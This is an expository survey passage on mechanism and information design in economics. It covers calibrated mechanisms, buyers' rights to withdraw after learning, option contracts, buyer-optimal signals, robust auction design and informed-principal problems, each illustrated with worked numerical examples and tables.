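If agents learn the state, a designer cannot earn more than in the state-contingent benchmark, but in many cases she earns just as much. Suppose again that types are independent of the state and rank in the same order in every state. For a buyer whose value is proportional to his type, the benchmark requires only that his expected value for what he gets, averaged over states, rise faster for higher types. Calibration requires that higher types get at least as much of the good as lower types in every state. If the best allocation in the benchmark already meets this requirement, the designer earns the same amount under calibration.

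Doval and Smolin give a sufficient condition in terms of the virtual surplus. Let u(q, θ, ω) be the buyer's payoff from an amount q before he pays, and w(q, θ, ω) the designer's own payoff from the allocation. The virtual surplus is

J = w + u − u_θ·(1 − F(θ))/f(θ),

where u_θ is the rate at which u rises with the type. Nothing is lost if J is supermodular in q and θ in every state, meaning that the designer's gain from allocating more never falls as the type rises.

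In their counterexample, an advertiser's type θ is his value per click, uniform on [0,1]. The number of clicks ω is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and he values the slot at θω. The platform's own payoff from showing his ad is 2(1 − 2θ), perhaps because users tire of large advertisers. The virtual surplus from giving him the slot is then

2(1 − 2θ) + ω(2θ − 1) = (ω − 2)(2θ − 1).

The platform would therefore like to show small advertisers when clicks are few and large ones when clicks are many. In the benchmark it can do this, because higher types still get more clicks on average. An advertiser with a type below 1/2 expects half a click, and one with a type above 1/2 expects one and a half. The platform's expected payoff is 1/4. Once advertisers know how many clicks to expect, the large ones would claim to be small whenever clicks are few. The platform can then implement only allocations that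 do not fall as the type rises. None of these yields a positive payoff when clicks are few, so the platform's expected payoff drops to 1/8.

Doval and Smolin's result that an advertising platform gains nothing by hiding its data rules out such preferences. Suppose a platform knows each advertiser's expected clicks ωᵢ and the value ω₀ᵢ that he gets from having the ad seen. In the benchmark, it gives the slot to the advertiser with the highest score

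wᵢ + φᵢ(θᵢ)·ωᵢ + ω₀ᵢ,

as long as that score is positive. Here φᵢ is Myerson's virtual value and wᵢ is the platform's own payoff from showing the ad. Suppose regularity holds, and a rise in an advertiser's type never makes the platform less keen to show his ad or increases its keenness to show a rival's by more. A higher type then wins at least as often in every state, so the same allocation still works when the platform publishes all its data.

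The platform's data can raise its revenue. Suppose two advertisers have values per click that are independent and uniform on [0,1]. One would get 3 clicks from winning the auction and the other would get 1, and each is equally likely to be the one with 3. If nobody knows which it is, both expect 2 clicks from winning, and the best auction earns 5/6 on average. If the platform knows, the best auction earns 8/9 on average, whether or not the platform tells the advertisers.

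### Patient buyers and changing contracts

Doval and Smolin justify calibration with a model in which a buyer faces the same mechanism in every period, forever. The state stays fixed, and he draws a new type each period, independently of the state. He sees what he gets and what he pays. He cares only about his long-run average payoff, which experimenting for a finite number of periods does not reduce.

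They prove that the long-run frequencies of types, states and outcomes that the designer can achieve are exactly those of two-stage mechanisms that satisfy the participation and incentive constraints. The buyer's belief eventually settles. After that, he learns nothing more from outcomes, so he must face the same terms in every state he still thinks possible, and he chooses the best option under those terms. He may stop experimenting before he has learned all the terms, but only if learning the rest would not raise his average payoff.

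The buyer in this model learns only from outcomes, not from his own enjoyment of the good. This is a strong assumption in the example with kinds L and R, because a buyer who pays 5/3 and then uses the good would notice whether it was worth 1 or 2 to him, or 3 or 1, and the pooling would fail. The assumption is more natural when the state concerns demand or the designer's costs. The theorem also relies on infinite patience, and it does not show how quickly a less patient buyer would learn or how much a seller could earn in the meantime.

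A designer might try to limit experiments by making today's terms depend on past reports. She can then punish the buyer if he reports any type more or less often than he would if he were truthful, so she only has to deter lies that preserve those frequencies. Suppose two types are equally likely and the buyer should get the good only when he is the higher type. Without payments, he would always claim to be the higher type. But if he may claim it only half the time, each false claim leaves him one fewer to make when it is true, so he gains nothing by lying.

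The designer can also permanently exclude a buyer who stays out once, so he takes part as long as his payoff is non-negative on average over his future types. Doval and Smolin show that she gains only these weaker constraints. She still cannot disclose different things to different types or hide more of the state. If she can use payments, the allocations of the good she can achieve are also the same as with a fixed mechanism.

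The payments themselves can be higher, however. In the example with two kinds of good, the seller could offer a subscription that delivers the good every period at a price of 11/6 and ends permanently if the buyer ever declines to pay. The buyer breaks even on average, so he keeps paying even in periods when he values the good at less than the price. The seller takes the full surplus without using her knowledge of which kind of good it is.

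### Several agents

With several agents, the equivalence holds in only one direction. Every calibrated mechanism corresponds to a generalised two-stage mechanism, in which the designer privately gives each agent a belief and terms that do not depend on the state. But some generalised two-stage mechanisms correspond to no calibrated mechanism.

Each agent learns only how his own reports affect his own outcomes. Suppose two bidders each have two equally likely types, independent of each other and of the state. In one state, the first bidder gets the object if their reports match and the second gets it if they differ. In the other state, the rule is reversed. Each bidder wins half the time in either state, whatever he reports, so neither learns anything about the state from his own results. An observer who saw both reports and the winner would know the state. The allocation can therefore depend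 on the state even after every agent has learned all he can, which is impossible with one agent.

A generalised two-stage mechanism may also reveal too little. If several sets of terms lead an agent to the same belief, the mechanism's constraints only have to hold on average across those sets. An agent who uses the mechanism repeatedly would learn which set he faces and might then want to lie or leave.

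Doval and Smolin leave open which combinations of individual terms are compatible with a single allocation rule, and when generalised two-stage and calibrated mechanisms coincide. Their auction result avoids both questions because full disclosure already achieves the benchmark. They also assume that agents' types are independent given the state, so that nobody learns about the state from what he infers about others' types. Their model of infinitely patient learning covers only one agent. With several, each agent's experiments would change the outcomes from which the others try to learn.

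## Whether agents may withdraw after they have learned

A buyer who uses a mechanism repeatedly can stop when he no longer likes its terms. Many buyers have similar protection in a single purchase, because the law or the shop's policy lets them cancel after learning more about the good. The cost to the seller depends on how much a buyer has learned when his right to cancel expires.

### An option contract with a refund

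In Eső and Szentes's car example, the buyer's value is v + z. He knows v at the start and learns z after choosing an option contract. A buyer with v = 1/2 pays a fee of 1/8 for the right to buy at 1/2. With probability 1/2, the car is worth less than 1/2 to him, so he doesn't buy and loses the fee. With probability 1/16, it is worth between 1/2 and 5/8, so he buys but doesn't recover the whole fee. He therefore loses money with probability 9/16, but he signs because he gains 1/8 on average.

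Suppose the buyer can cancel after learning z and get back everything he has paid. He keeps the car only if it is worth more than the fee and the strike price together, so each contract amounts to a single price equal to their sum. For the contract meant for type v, that sum is 1 − v + v²/2, which falls from 1 for the lowest type to 1/2 for the highest. Everyone would choose the contract that costs 1/2, and the seller would earn 1/4. She would earn more, 9/32, by replacing the menu with a single price of 3/4, but this is still less than the original 1/3.

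Krähmer and Strausz (2014), in *Optimal Sales Contracts with Withdrawal Rights*, show that a single price is the best option contract under very general conditions. Their motivation is a 2011 EU directive that gives consumers two weeks to withdraw from online and mail-order purchases and obliges the seller to reimburse all payments. In their model, the buyer has one of finitely many types when he signs, and learns his exact value before he decides whether to withdraw. His value may turn out to equal the strike price, in which case he gains nothing from buying, and any advance fee would leave him with a loss and lead him to withdraw. The seller therefore cannot charge him for signing, but can pay him to sign.

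The seller can replace any menu that meets this restriction with a single contract and earn at least as much profit. That contract has the lowest strike price on the menu that covers her cost, and it includes no fee or payment to the buyer. Buyers who used to choose a strike price below her cost were losing her money, and now they don't. The others face a strike price no higher than before, so they buy at least as often and the gain from trade is at least as large. They keep no more of that gain than before, because each of them could have chosen this contract from the old menu on terms at least as good. This argument does not require the types to rank in any particular way.

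It doesn't cover lotteries, however. The seller could let some types choose, once they know their values, between the good at a high price and a chance of getting it at a lower one. Krähmer and Strausz rule out any gain from this if, for every pair of types i and j,

(1 − F_i(x))/f_j(x) never rises with x.

When i and j are the same type, this is the familiar hazard-rate condition. When they differ, the condition is new, and it holds if no type's density ever falls. A single posted price is then the best contract of any kind. With several buyers, the seller does best with Myerson's auction instead of the handicap auction.

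These results take the buyer's early information as given. A seller who also controls the stages in which the buyer learns may be able to create types that violate the condition. *Supplement to "Information design and sequential screening with ex post participation constraint"* (Heumann, 2020) gives an example in which the buyer learns in two periods and the seller earns more than she could with any static mechanism. According to Krähmer and Strausz, the best contracts in an earlier version of Heumann's model use lotteries.

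### Who gains from the right to withdraw

The condition holds in the earlier example, where two equally likely types have value distributions ω and ω² and the cost is 1/4. Under full disclosure, a right to withdraw cuts the seller's profit from 0.294 with option contracts to 0.186 with a single price of 0.651. The buyers' average payoff doubles from 0.042 to 0.084, but the total gain from trade falls from 0.336 to 0.270. The main loss comes from high types, who previously bought whenever their value exceeded the cost and now buy only when it exceeds 0.651.

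The total can also rise. If the high type's distribution is ω¹⁰, the total goes from 0.374 to 0.379, because the low type now buys at values above 0.784 instead of above 0.871.

A right to withdraw can even hurt both sides. Suppose a good costs nothing to supply and will turn out to be worth 1 or 2 to the buyer. Half the buyers think the probability of 2 is 1/2, and the rest think it is 3/4. Without the right, the seller does best to charge everyone 1.5 in advance, which leaves the optimistic buyers a rent of 0.25. With the right, the seller can charge 1 and always sell, or charge 2 and sell with probability 5/8. She earns more by charging 2, but her revenue still falls from 1.5 to 1.25, and the buyers' rent disappears.

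Often the seller can keep part of an advance payment. In the example with ω and ω², the low type expects to gain 0.061 at the price of 0.651. If the seller may keep up to 0.061, she adds that amount to the price as a non-refundable fee and still offers everyone the same contract. If she may keep 0.339, the largest fee in her unrestricted menu, the buyer's right to withdraw no longer constrains her. Employers and public purchasers face similar limits. Employees can usually resign, and labour law often forbids employers to demand a bond from them. A contractor who finds that a job costs too much can go bankrupt.

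In this model, a monopolist never voluntarily offers a right to withdraw. Many online retailers, however, accept returns on more generous terms than the law requires. Krähmer and Strausz suggest that sellers may do this to signal quality, which their main model leaves out.

### Replacing the fee with a higher price

The seller has more freedom if the buyer must decide after hearing her signal but before learning his exact value. Economists distinguish three participation constraints:

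- An interim constraint requires the buyer to expect no loss when he knows only his type.
- A posterior constraint requires him to expect no loss given his type and everything the mechanism has told him.
- An ex post constraint requires that he suffer no loss once he knows his exact value.

Option contracts satisfy the interim constraint, while Krähmer and Strausz impose the ex post constraint. Pham (2024), in *How Information Design Shapes Optimal Selling Mechanisms*, shows that, without lotteries, replacing the interim constraint with the posterior one does not reduce the seller's revenue. In the main model, the buyer's value depends on his type and on a state independent of it, and only he sees the signal.

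Suppose a type pays a fee F, faces a strike price R and ends up buying with probability Q. The seller can drop the fee, tell him BUY in the cases where he would have bought and PASS otherwise, and charge

R + F/Q.

The buyer still buys as often as before and pays the same on average. His expected payoff was not negative, and all of it now comes from the times he hears BUY, so he is willing to buy when he hears it. Because the state is independent of the type, a buyer who imitates another type hears BUY as often as an honest buyer of that type does. If he buys whenever he hears it, he also pays the same on average as he would have paid before for buying in those cases.

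In the car example, type v buys when z is at least 1 − 2v, which has probability v. The new price is

1 − v + (v²/2)/v = 1 − v/2.

Every type values the car at 1 on average after BUY and at 0 after PASS. If type v takes the contract meant for type w, he gains at most the larger of w·v − w²/2 and 0, and this bound is highest at w = v. The seller again earns 1/3, without charging an advance fee.

A similar change works in the example with ω and ω², although the types differ in how likely they are to hear BUY. The low type already pays no fee in Li and Shi's mechanism. The seller can tell the high type only whether his value exceeds 1/4 and charge him 0.678 if it does. She still earns 0.326, more than the 0.186 she gets when buyers can withdraw after learning their exact values.

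Pham concludes that consumer protections such as the EU directive do not necessarily harm sellers. But the proof covers the directive only if consumers learn nothing beyond the seller's signal before their two weeks end. In the car example, type 1/2 pays 3/4 after BUY, and a quarter of the time the car is worth less to him than that. If he found out in time, he would return it. Under the directive, consumers are expected to try on a garment at home, which would reveal much of what they want to know about its fit.

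### Why keener buyers face lower prices

In the new car contracts, types with higher v face lower prices. Wei and Green (2024), in *(Reverse) Price Discrimination with Information Design*, find the same pattern for a customer whose willingness to pay depends on his type and on the good's quality. The best menu pairs prices with tests, and the good news that higher types receive is less informative about quality.

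This is because the seller wants to sell to high types even when quality is poor, so their BUY signal covers a wide range of qualities. She sells to low types only when quality is high. BUY is therefore better news for a low type and raises what he is willing to pay. In the car example, this exactly offsets the difference in v, so all types have the same estimate after BUY. High types must also keep some rent, so their price must be lower.

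Low types need the selective signal, so they don't choose the cheaper contract. If type 0.2 took the highest type's contract, he would always hear BUY and pay 0.5 for a car worth 0.2 to him on average. High types pay less per purchase but more on average, since they buy more often. Type 0.2 pays 0.9 one time in five, for an average of 0.18, while the highest type always pays 0.5. Pham compares such menus to the travel sites Priceline and Hotwire, where customers can book a hotel with full details at the standard price or with few details at a discount.

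Wei and Green find that controlling information creates surplus on the extensive margin (who buys at all) and destroys it on the intensive margin (how often those buyers trade). If the car seller disclosed nothing and charged 1/2, types below 1/2 would never buy. The menu lets them buy when the shock is good, which adds 1/8 to the average gain from trade. Types above 1/2 would always have bought, but under the menu they sometimes refuse. When a good is always worth more than it costs, every refusal wastes surplus. In the car example, the refusals lose no surplus on average, because the values given up average zero.

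### A menu or a single price

The price order also determines whether the seller earns less when only the buyer sees his signal. Pham compares private signals with public ones, which the seller also sees, for a good that costs the seller nothing and never has negative value to the buyer. With public signals, one of the seller's best mechanisms gives each type a threshold test and a price that he pays only if he buys. Pham proves that the same menu works with private signals if and only if the highest type has the lowest price. The highest type always buys, so if another type's price were lower, he could choose that contract and buy at that price whatever signal he received.

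With two types, the outcome depends on whether the test can reverse their ranking. The high type's estimate after bad news must be no higher than the low type's after good news. Suppose the types are equally likely, the low type values the good at ω, and the high type values it at ω + Δ, where ω is uniform between 0 and 10. For any threshold, the difference between these two estimates is Δ − 5, so the test reverses the ranking if Δ is below 5. (The paper prints this inequality backwards.)

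When Δ is 4, the seller tells the low type whether ω exceeds 4 and charges him 7 if it does. She tells the high type nothing and charges him 6.6. If the high type took the low type's contract and learned that ω did not exceed 4, he would value the good at only 6 and would not buy. The seller earns 5.4, the same as with public signals and more than the 5 she would earn if she disclosed nothing.

When Δ is 6, the seller using the corresponding menu would tell the low type whether ω exceeds 6 and charge him 8, while charging the high type 8.6. But the high type would value the good at 9 even after bad news, so he would take the cheaper contract and always buy. The seller's best option is to tell everyone whether ω exceeds 5 and charge 7.5. The high type then buys regardless, and the low type buys only after good news. She earns 5.625, compared with 5.9 if she could see the signals. When types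 differ this much, information about the state no longer helps to separate them, and a single price is best, as in Myerson's problem with one buyer.

With more types, a menu of threshold tests and prices remains optimal under a stronger kind of reversal. Each type buys in some states where the next lower type doesn't, and his average value for the good in those extra states must fall as types rise. A single price and test are optimal if no threshold test reverses the ranking of any two neighbouring types. This condition cannot hold when types form a continuum, since neighbours are then arbitrarily close, but Pham shows that a single price is approximately optimal if threshold tests can reverse the ranking only of very close types.

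Between these cases, lotteries can help. A version of one of Pham's examples has two equally likely states and three equally likely types. The good is worth 0 or 5 to the first type, 0 or 7 to the second, and 6.5 or 10 to the third. Without lotteries, the seller earns the most by excluding the first type. She charges the second type 7 after revealing the state and the third 6.75 without revealing it, for revenue of 3.417. If she sold to the first type, the third type could buy in both states at the first type's price, which is at most 5.

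The seller can instead charge the second and third types 6.5 and, in the good state, sell the first type a one-in-four chance of getting the good for 1.25. The third type doesn't want such a small chance, and revenue rises to 3.458.

### An auction that stops informing the winner

In the handicap auction, a bidder who pays the first-round fee and then loses would want his money back. *Sequential Information Disclosure in Auctions* (Bergemann and Wambach, 2013) reaches the same allocation with an ascending auction in which the seller releases information gradually. Each losing bidder learns his true value, while the winner learns only that his value is high enough to win.

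Suppose two bidders have values uniform on [0,1] and start with no private information. The seller raises a threshold from zero and tells each bidder when it reaches his value, and he then drops out. If the first to leave has value y, the other knows only that his own value lies between y and 1. He estimates it at (1 + y)/2, and the seller can charge him that amount. Since y averages 1/3, she earns 2/3 on average, which is the full surplus. Eső and Szentes's entry fees earn the same, but each bidder pays before he knows whether he will win.

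The auction satisfies the posterior constraint, and bidders are willing to be honest given everything the mechanism has told them. But it violates the ex post constraint. If the losing bidder's value is 0.4, the winner pays 0.7, and half the time the object is worth less than that to him. If he could return it after learning his value, he would do so in those cases, and the seller could then earn no more than the 0.417 that Myerson's auction earns.

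### Bets and fines that the buyer can cancel

Full extraction through correlation can fail if buyers may withdraw, even when they know their own values from the start. In the demand example, the seller's revenue falls from 3/4 to 7/12 if the buyer can leave once he sees the price, as Doval and Smolin's result for private values implies.

A deposit restores part of the gain. Suppose the seller can keep a deposit of 1/3 from a buyer who withdraws. She can offer the good outright for 1, or charge 1/3 and deliver it only if demand is low. The buyer with value 1/2 thinks low demand has probability 2/3, so he breaks even on the conditional offer. The buyer with value 1 thinks it has probability 1/3, so he would also break even on that offer, and he is willing to pay 1 for the good outright. Revenue is 2/3. To earn the full 3/4, the seller would have to be able to keep 1 from the buyer with value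 1/2, twice what the good is worth to him.

Krähmer's hidden tests can fail if buyers may withdraw, even though honest buyers never lose money. In the fit example, only the fine stops an optimist from misreporting his score. If he can cancel when he learns of the fine, he gains 3/4 on average by reporting a 3 after seeing a 1, so the seller needs a contract that also binds buyers who lie.

The table shows how much the seller earns in these examples when she doesn't use lotteries. The last two columns assume that a buyer who leaves gets all his money back.

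| Source of the gain | Buyer cannot leave after signing | Buyer can leave once he knows what the mechanism has told him | Buyer can leave once he knows his exact value and the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option contracts with full disclosure, distributions ω and ω² | 0.294 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Threshold tests, same distributions | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.186 |
| Menu of tests and prices, car example | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.281 |
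| Gradual disclosure to two uninformed bidders | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.417 |
| Bets on the state, demand example | 0.750 | 0.583 | 0.583 |

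## Who controls the information, and whether the designer can be held to a plan

A right to withdraw protects a buyer once he has learned something, but the seller may still decide what he learns. Buyers also learn from independent reviews, inspectors and friends, and regulators can make sellers publish facts they would rather leave out. A seller who doesn't control this information can only respond to it, and may earn less than she would from fully informed buyers.

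### Information chosen for the buyer

Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, ask which signal is best for a single buyer if the seller responds with the price that maximizes her profit. The buyer starts with no private information. The good costs the seller nothing and always has a positive value to the buyer, so trade is always worthwhile. The seller knows how the buyer's signal works but not what it showed him.

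The best signal for the buyer gives him only partial information about his value. He earns no rent if he learns nothing, and if he learns his exact value, the seller sets a price that many buyers refuse.

To find it, start from any signal and let π be the seller's profit under it. No price w can earn her more than π, so the probability that the buyer's estimate is at least w cannot exceed π/w. Now consider a distribution of estimates that reaches this limit at every price up to a cap B:

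G(w) = 1 − π/w for π ≤ w < B, with the remaining probability π/B at B.

Choose B so that the average estimate is still μ, the buyer's average value. Roesler and Szentes show that this distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of the original one, so some signal produces it. Demand is now unit-elastic, meaning that sales are inversely proportional to price, so every price from π to B earns π. The seller is therefore willing to charge π, the lowest estimate. The buyer always buys at that price, so the gain from trade is μ, the largest possible. The seller earns no more than before, and the buyer gets μ − π, at least as much as under the original signal.

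His best signal is therefore the one of this form with the lowest feasible π. If values are uniform on [0,1], π is about 0.204 and B about 0.87.

| What the buyer learns | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| His exact value | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| The signal that is best for him | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.296 |
| A signal with the same distribution of estimates, chosen out of the seller's sight | 0.715 | 0.204 | 0.041 |

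With the best signal, the buyer always buys, although the good is worth less than the price to him about a fifth of the time. Because the information never changes his decision, it helps him only by making higher prices unprofitable. This result relies on the seller picking the lowest of several equally profitable prices, but that is a minor weakness, since moving every estimate slightly towards the mean would make the lowest price strictly the best for her.

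The same signal also minimises the seller's profit. Roesler and Szentes show that a suitable choice of signal can produce any division of the gains in which the buyer gets at least zero, the seller gets at least 0.204 and the total is at most 0.5.

The last row of the table comes from *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021), where the seller cannot see which signal the buyer has chosen. She can no longer safely charge 0.204. At that price, the buyer would gain by finding out whether his value exceeds 0.204, and she would then want to charge a much higher price to those who buy. With the unit-elastic distribution, the only price that gives him no reason to learn more is 0.715, because his signal already tells him whether his value is above it. He buys with probability 0.285.

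When learning is free, there is also an equilibrium in which the buyer learns his exact value and pays 0.5. But Ravid and colleagues prove that when learning is costly, the outcome approaches the one in the last row as the cost falls to zero. They conclude that having information can be much better for a buyer than being able to get it cheaply. Roesler and Szentes's buyer does well partly because the seller can see that he has committed to staying partly uninformed.

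To get 0.296, the buyer also needs the seller to be unable to provide the information he has not learned. A seller who can provide it can always inform him fully and earn 0.25, which leaves the buyer with at most 0.25. Kartik and Zhong (2023), in *Lemonade from Lemons*, cite work by Terstiege and Wasser that qualifies Roesler and Szentes's result by letting the seller add information.

### Several buyers facing Myerson's auction

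With one buyer, the information that is best for him is also the worst for the seller. Chen and Yang (2020), in *Information Design in Optimal Auctions*, show that this need not hold with several buyers. In their model, each buyer's value is 0 or 1, the buyers receive independent signals, and the seller responds with Myerson's auction.

Suppose there are two buyers, and each has a value of 1 with probability 1/10 and 0 otherwise. The worst information for the seller gives each buyer a unit-elastic distribution of estimates from about 0.02 to 1. The virtual value is then 0 for every estimate below 1, so the seller's expected revenue is only the probability that at least one buyer is certain their value is 1, which is about 0.04.

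With the information that is best for the buyers, each buyer learns about half the time that his value is 0. If both learn this, the good goes unsold, but no surplus is lost. Their other value estimates are higher, and the good more often goes to a buyer who wants it.

| What each buyer learns | Seller's revenue | Buyers' total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.100 | 0 |
| His exact value | 0.190 | 0 |
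| The signal that is worst for the seller | 0.040 | 0.119 |
| The signal that is best for the buyers | 0.050 | 0.126 |

These figures are for signals that treat the buyers alike. Chen and Yang find that treating identical buyers differently can give them more in total, but never minimises the seller's revenue. Both symmetric signals approach no disclosure as the number of buyers grows. With many buyers, someone will almost certainly receive the most favourable signal, and the seller can charge him accordingly, so the price stays low only if the buyers' estimates are nearly equal.

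The result is different if the seller cannot change the auction in response. In a second-price auction without a reserve, she would choose to reveal low values and pool high ones. Bergemann and colleagues find that the policies that favour bidders pool low values and reveal high ones. With three bidders and values uniform on [0,1], pooling the lowest half of values and revealing the rest raises the bidders' total payoff from 0.25 under full disclosure to about 0.266. Pooling lowers the bids of bidders with the higher pooled values, and those bids are more likely to set the price than the bids of bidders with the lower pooled values.

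### A seller who does not know what buyers know

Both models assume that the seller knows the distribution of buyers' estimates. Suppose instead that she faces a single buyer, knows only that the buyer's true value is uniformly distributed on [0,1], and wants to guarantee herself some revenue whatever the buyer has learned.

A fixed price p guarantees the seller little revenue. The buyer's signal might pool all values from 0 to just under 2p. Their average is just under p, so she would sell with a probability of only about 1 − 2p. The most revenue she can guarantee with a fixed price is 0.125, by charging 0.25.

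A random price guarantees more. Suppose she draws a price between 0.204 and 0.715, with a density proportional to 1/p. A buyer whose estimate w lies in this range then pays, on average,

(w − 0.204)/1.256,

where 1.256 is the logarithm of 0.715/0.204. A buyer with a higher estimate pays as if it were 0.715, and one with a lower estimate pays nothing. Expected revenue is therefore at least the average of min(w, 0.715), less 0.204, divided by 1.256. Pooling can only raise that average, so it is lowest when the buyer knows his exact value, when it is about 0.459. The seller can thus count on about 0.204.

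No mechanism can guarantee more, because none earns more than 0.204 against Roesler and Szentes's signal. Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, put this argument in general terms. A mechanism's guarantee is the least it earns under any information and any equilibrium, and an information structure's potential is the most any mechanism can earn under it. No guarantee can exceed any potential, so if a mechanism's guarantee equals an information structure's potential, neither the seller nor an adversary choosing the information can do better.

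Brooks and Du (2021), in *Optimal Auction Design with Common Values*, find such a pair for several bidders and a good that is worth the same to all of them, such as a mineral deposit. The seller knows the distribution of the common value but not what each bidder knows about it or about the other bidders.

In the worst case, the bidders' signals are independent, because if they were correlated, the seller could profit from Cremer and McLean's bets. The expected value of the good depends only on the sum of the signals. All bidders then have the same virtual value, so the seller does not care which of them gets the good. Where she would do better to keep the good, the worst information adds just enough noise to make her indifferent between keeping and selling it. With a single buyer, unit-elastic demand similarly makes her indifferent among prices.

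The mechanism with the best guarantee is a proportional auction. In the simplest cases, each bidder asks for a quantity of the good, or a probability of winning it. If the requests add up to less than the whole, all bidders get what they asked for. Otherwise, the seller divides the good in proportion to the requests. The price per unit depends only on the total requested. A bidder can always ask for nothing and pay nothing.

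If the value is uniform on [0,1] and the good costs nothing, this auction guarantees at least 56 percent of the expected value with two bidders, compared with about 41 percent for the random price with a single buyer. As the number of bidders grows, the guarantee approaches the full expected gain from trade. Du (2018) proved this limit earlier in *Robust Mechanisms Under Common Valuation*, using a different auction, which also has the best guarantee when there is only one bidder.

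The model assumes that the bidders all understand the information structure, so the seller could ask them about it. Brooks and Du reply that an information structure is a stylised description of behaviour, and that real bidders could not report it. They also admit that assuming the seller knows nothing about what buyers know is as extreme as assuming the seller knows it exactly. The guarantee is most useful as a warning about mechanisms that depend on exact beliefs, such as large side-bets.

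### Information that agents produce

Sometimes information exists only because someone worked to produce it. In *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (Tian, 2026), agents take actions that the principal, who writes the contract, cannot see, and these actions affect what everyone later learns.

In one of Tian's examples, an agent can exert effort to make tomorrow's evidence about a state more accurate, and the principal uses that evidence to decide how much output to order. The state is equally likely to be good or bad. With effort e, the evidence is right with probability (1 + √(1/4 + e))/2, but it is favourable half the time, whatever the effort. A payment based on the evidence therefore cannot reward effort, so the agent exerts none.

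For instance, suppose the state is worth +1 or −1 per unit of output to the principal, and effort e costs e². A principal who could contract on effort would ask for e = 1/4, and the evidence would be right about 85 percent of the time. With hidden effort, the evidence is right only 75 percent of the time, and the net gain from it falls from 0.1875 to 0.125. No disclosure policy can make up the difference, because the principal can disclose only what the agent has produced.

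Eső and Szentes's irrelevance theorem covers only rules that the principal can implement, which limits its use. In Tian's example, the principal cannot implement the effort she wants. Tian also shows that choosing incentives and disclosure one after the other can be worse than choosing them together.

If verifying values is costly, revealing low values and pooling high ones may no longer be best for a seller in a second-price auction. When bidders choose how much to learn, a first-price auction can earn more than a second-price one, the reverse of Milgrom and Weber's ranking for bidders with fixed information.

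### Commitment to the test and to the price

A seller who controls the information also has to persuade buyers that she will keep to her plan. She may be able to commit to a test, a price, both or neither. In the uniform example with a cost of 0.2, she needs to commit to only one of the two.

| What the seller can commit to | Her best plan | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| The test only | Run the BUY test, then charge 0.6 | 0.32 |
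| The price only | Charge a fee of 0.32 with a strike price of 0.2, then let the buyer learn his value | 0.32 |
| Neither | Charge 0.5 to a buyer who ignores her recommendation | 0.30 |

The seller does not need to commit to a price when she uses the BUY test. A buyer who hears BUY estimates his value at 0.6, so 0.6 is the price she would choose anyway. But she must commit to the test, since she could otherwise increase sales by always recommending BUY.

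The option contract has the opposite weakness. Once the buyer has paid the fee and learned his value, the seller would like to raise the strike price from 0.2 to 0.6. A buyer who foresaw this would pay a fee of at most 0.08, his expected gain at the higher price, and the seller's profit would fall to 0.24. If she can commit to the strike price, however, she does not need to commit to the test, because she makes no profit on the sale itself and so has no reason to mislead the buyer.

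In some models, a seller loses nothing by committing to a disclosure policy first and choosing the selling rules afterwards. This is true in Bergemann and Pesendorfer's model, because the best auction for any given information is the one she would choose after buyers receive it. She does lose when her plan includes promises she would later want to break.

Buyers with private types usually need such promises. In the example with value distributions ω and ω², the version without advance fees charges the high type 0.678 if his value exceeds 1/4. By choosing this contract, he reveals his type, and the seller can infer that his estimate after good news is 0.70. The seller would then want to raise the price to 0.70 to take his remaining rent. A high type who expected this would choose the low type's contract instead.

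Contracts that depend on the state raise the same problem. In the example with L and R goods, the seller's revenue falls from 5/3 to 19/12 if the seller has to disclose first and choose the terms afterwards.

### A seller who already knows the state

Commitment is harder still if the seller knows the state before she makes any offer, because the buyer can then infer something about the state from the offer itself. Economists call this the informed-principal problem, which Myerson analysed in 1983. He observed that the seller can always avoid revealing information through her offer by proposing the same contract in every state and letting its terms depend on what she reports afterwards. But she might prefer different contracts in different states, and the buyer may draw conclusions if she departs from the contract the buyer expects.

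The problem disappears in some cases. In a 1990 paper, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole studied a principal whose information does not directly affect the agent's payoff. If both sides are risk-neutral about money and their information is independent, the principal does exactly as well as if her information were public.

Suppose the buyer's value is uniform on [0,1] and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.4, which only she knows. She can charge 0.5 when her cost is 0 and 0.7 when it is 0.4. The buyer does not care what her cost is, so his beliefs about it cannot hurt her. Her expected profit is 0.25 at the low cost and 0.09 at the high cost, the most she can earn in each case. No contract earns more on average, because the buyer's virtual value does not depend on her cost. Skreta's irrelevance result for a seller who knows something about her buyers has a similar basis. Maskin and Tirole found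 that without risk neutrality, the principal can generally do better by concealing her information.

She can also do better if the buyer's type is correlated with the state. In the demand example, the contract that earned the full surplus gave the good away when demand was low. A seller who already knew that demand was low would rather charge 1/2. But she could offer this menu instead:

| | Payment if demand is low | Payment if demand is high |
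|---|---|---|
| Contract for the buyer with value 1/2 | 0 | 3/2 |
| Contract for the buyer with value 1 | 2 | 1/2 |

Both buyers break even, and neither gains by taking the other's contract. The seller earns 2/3 when demand is low and 5/6 when it is high, which is the full surplus in each state. With posted prices she would earn 1/2 and 2/3, so she prefers the menu even after she has seen demand. Like the original contract, the menu works only if she cannot misstate demand.

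If the state affects the good's value to the buyer, knowing the state can hurt the seller. Suppose the good costs the seller nothing and is worth 1 or 2 to the buyer with equal probability, and the buyer does not know which. A seller who did not know either would charge 1.5. If the seller knows the value but cannot prove it, in one equilibrium she charges 1 in both cases, because the buyer would take any higher price as a sign that the good is worth only 1 and refuse to buy. In another equilibrium she charges 1.5 in both cases, so her profit depends on how the buyer interprets her price.

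Kartik and Zhong show that if the low value were 0 instead of 1, the buyer could get the good for free and take the entire surplus, even though the seller sets the price. This cannot happen if the seller commits to a price before she learns the value, or if she can prove what the good is worth. In either case, she would earn 1.5 on average in the example with values 1 and 2.
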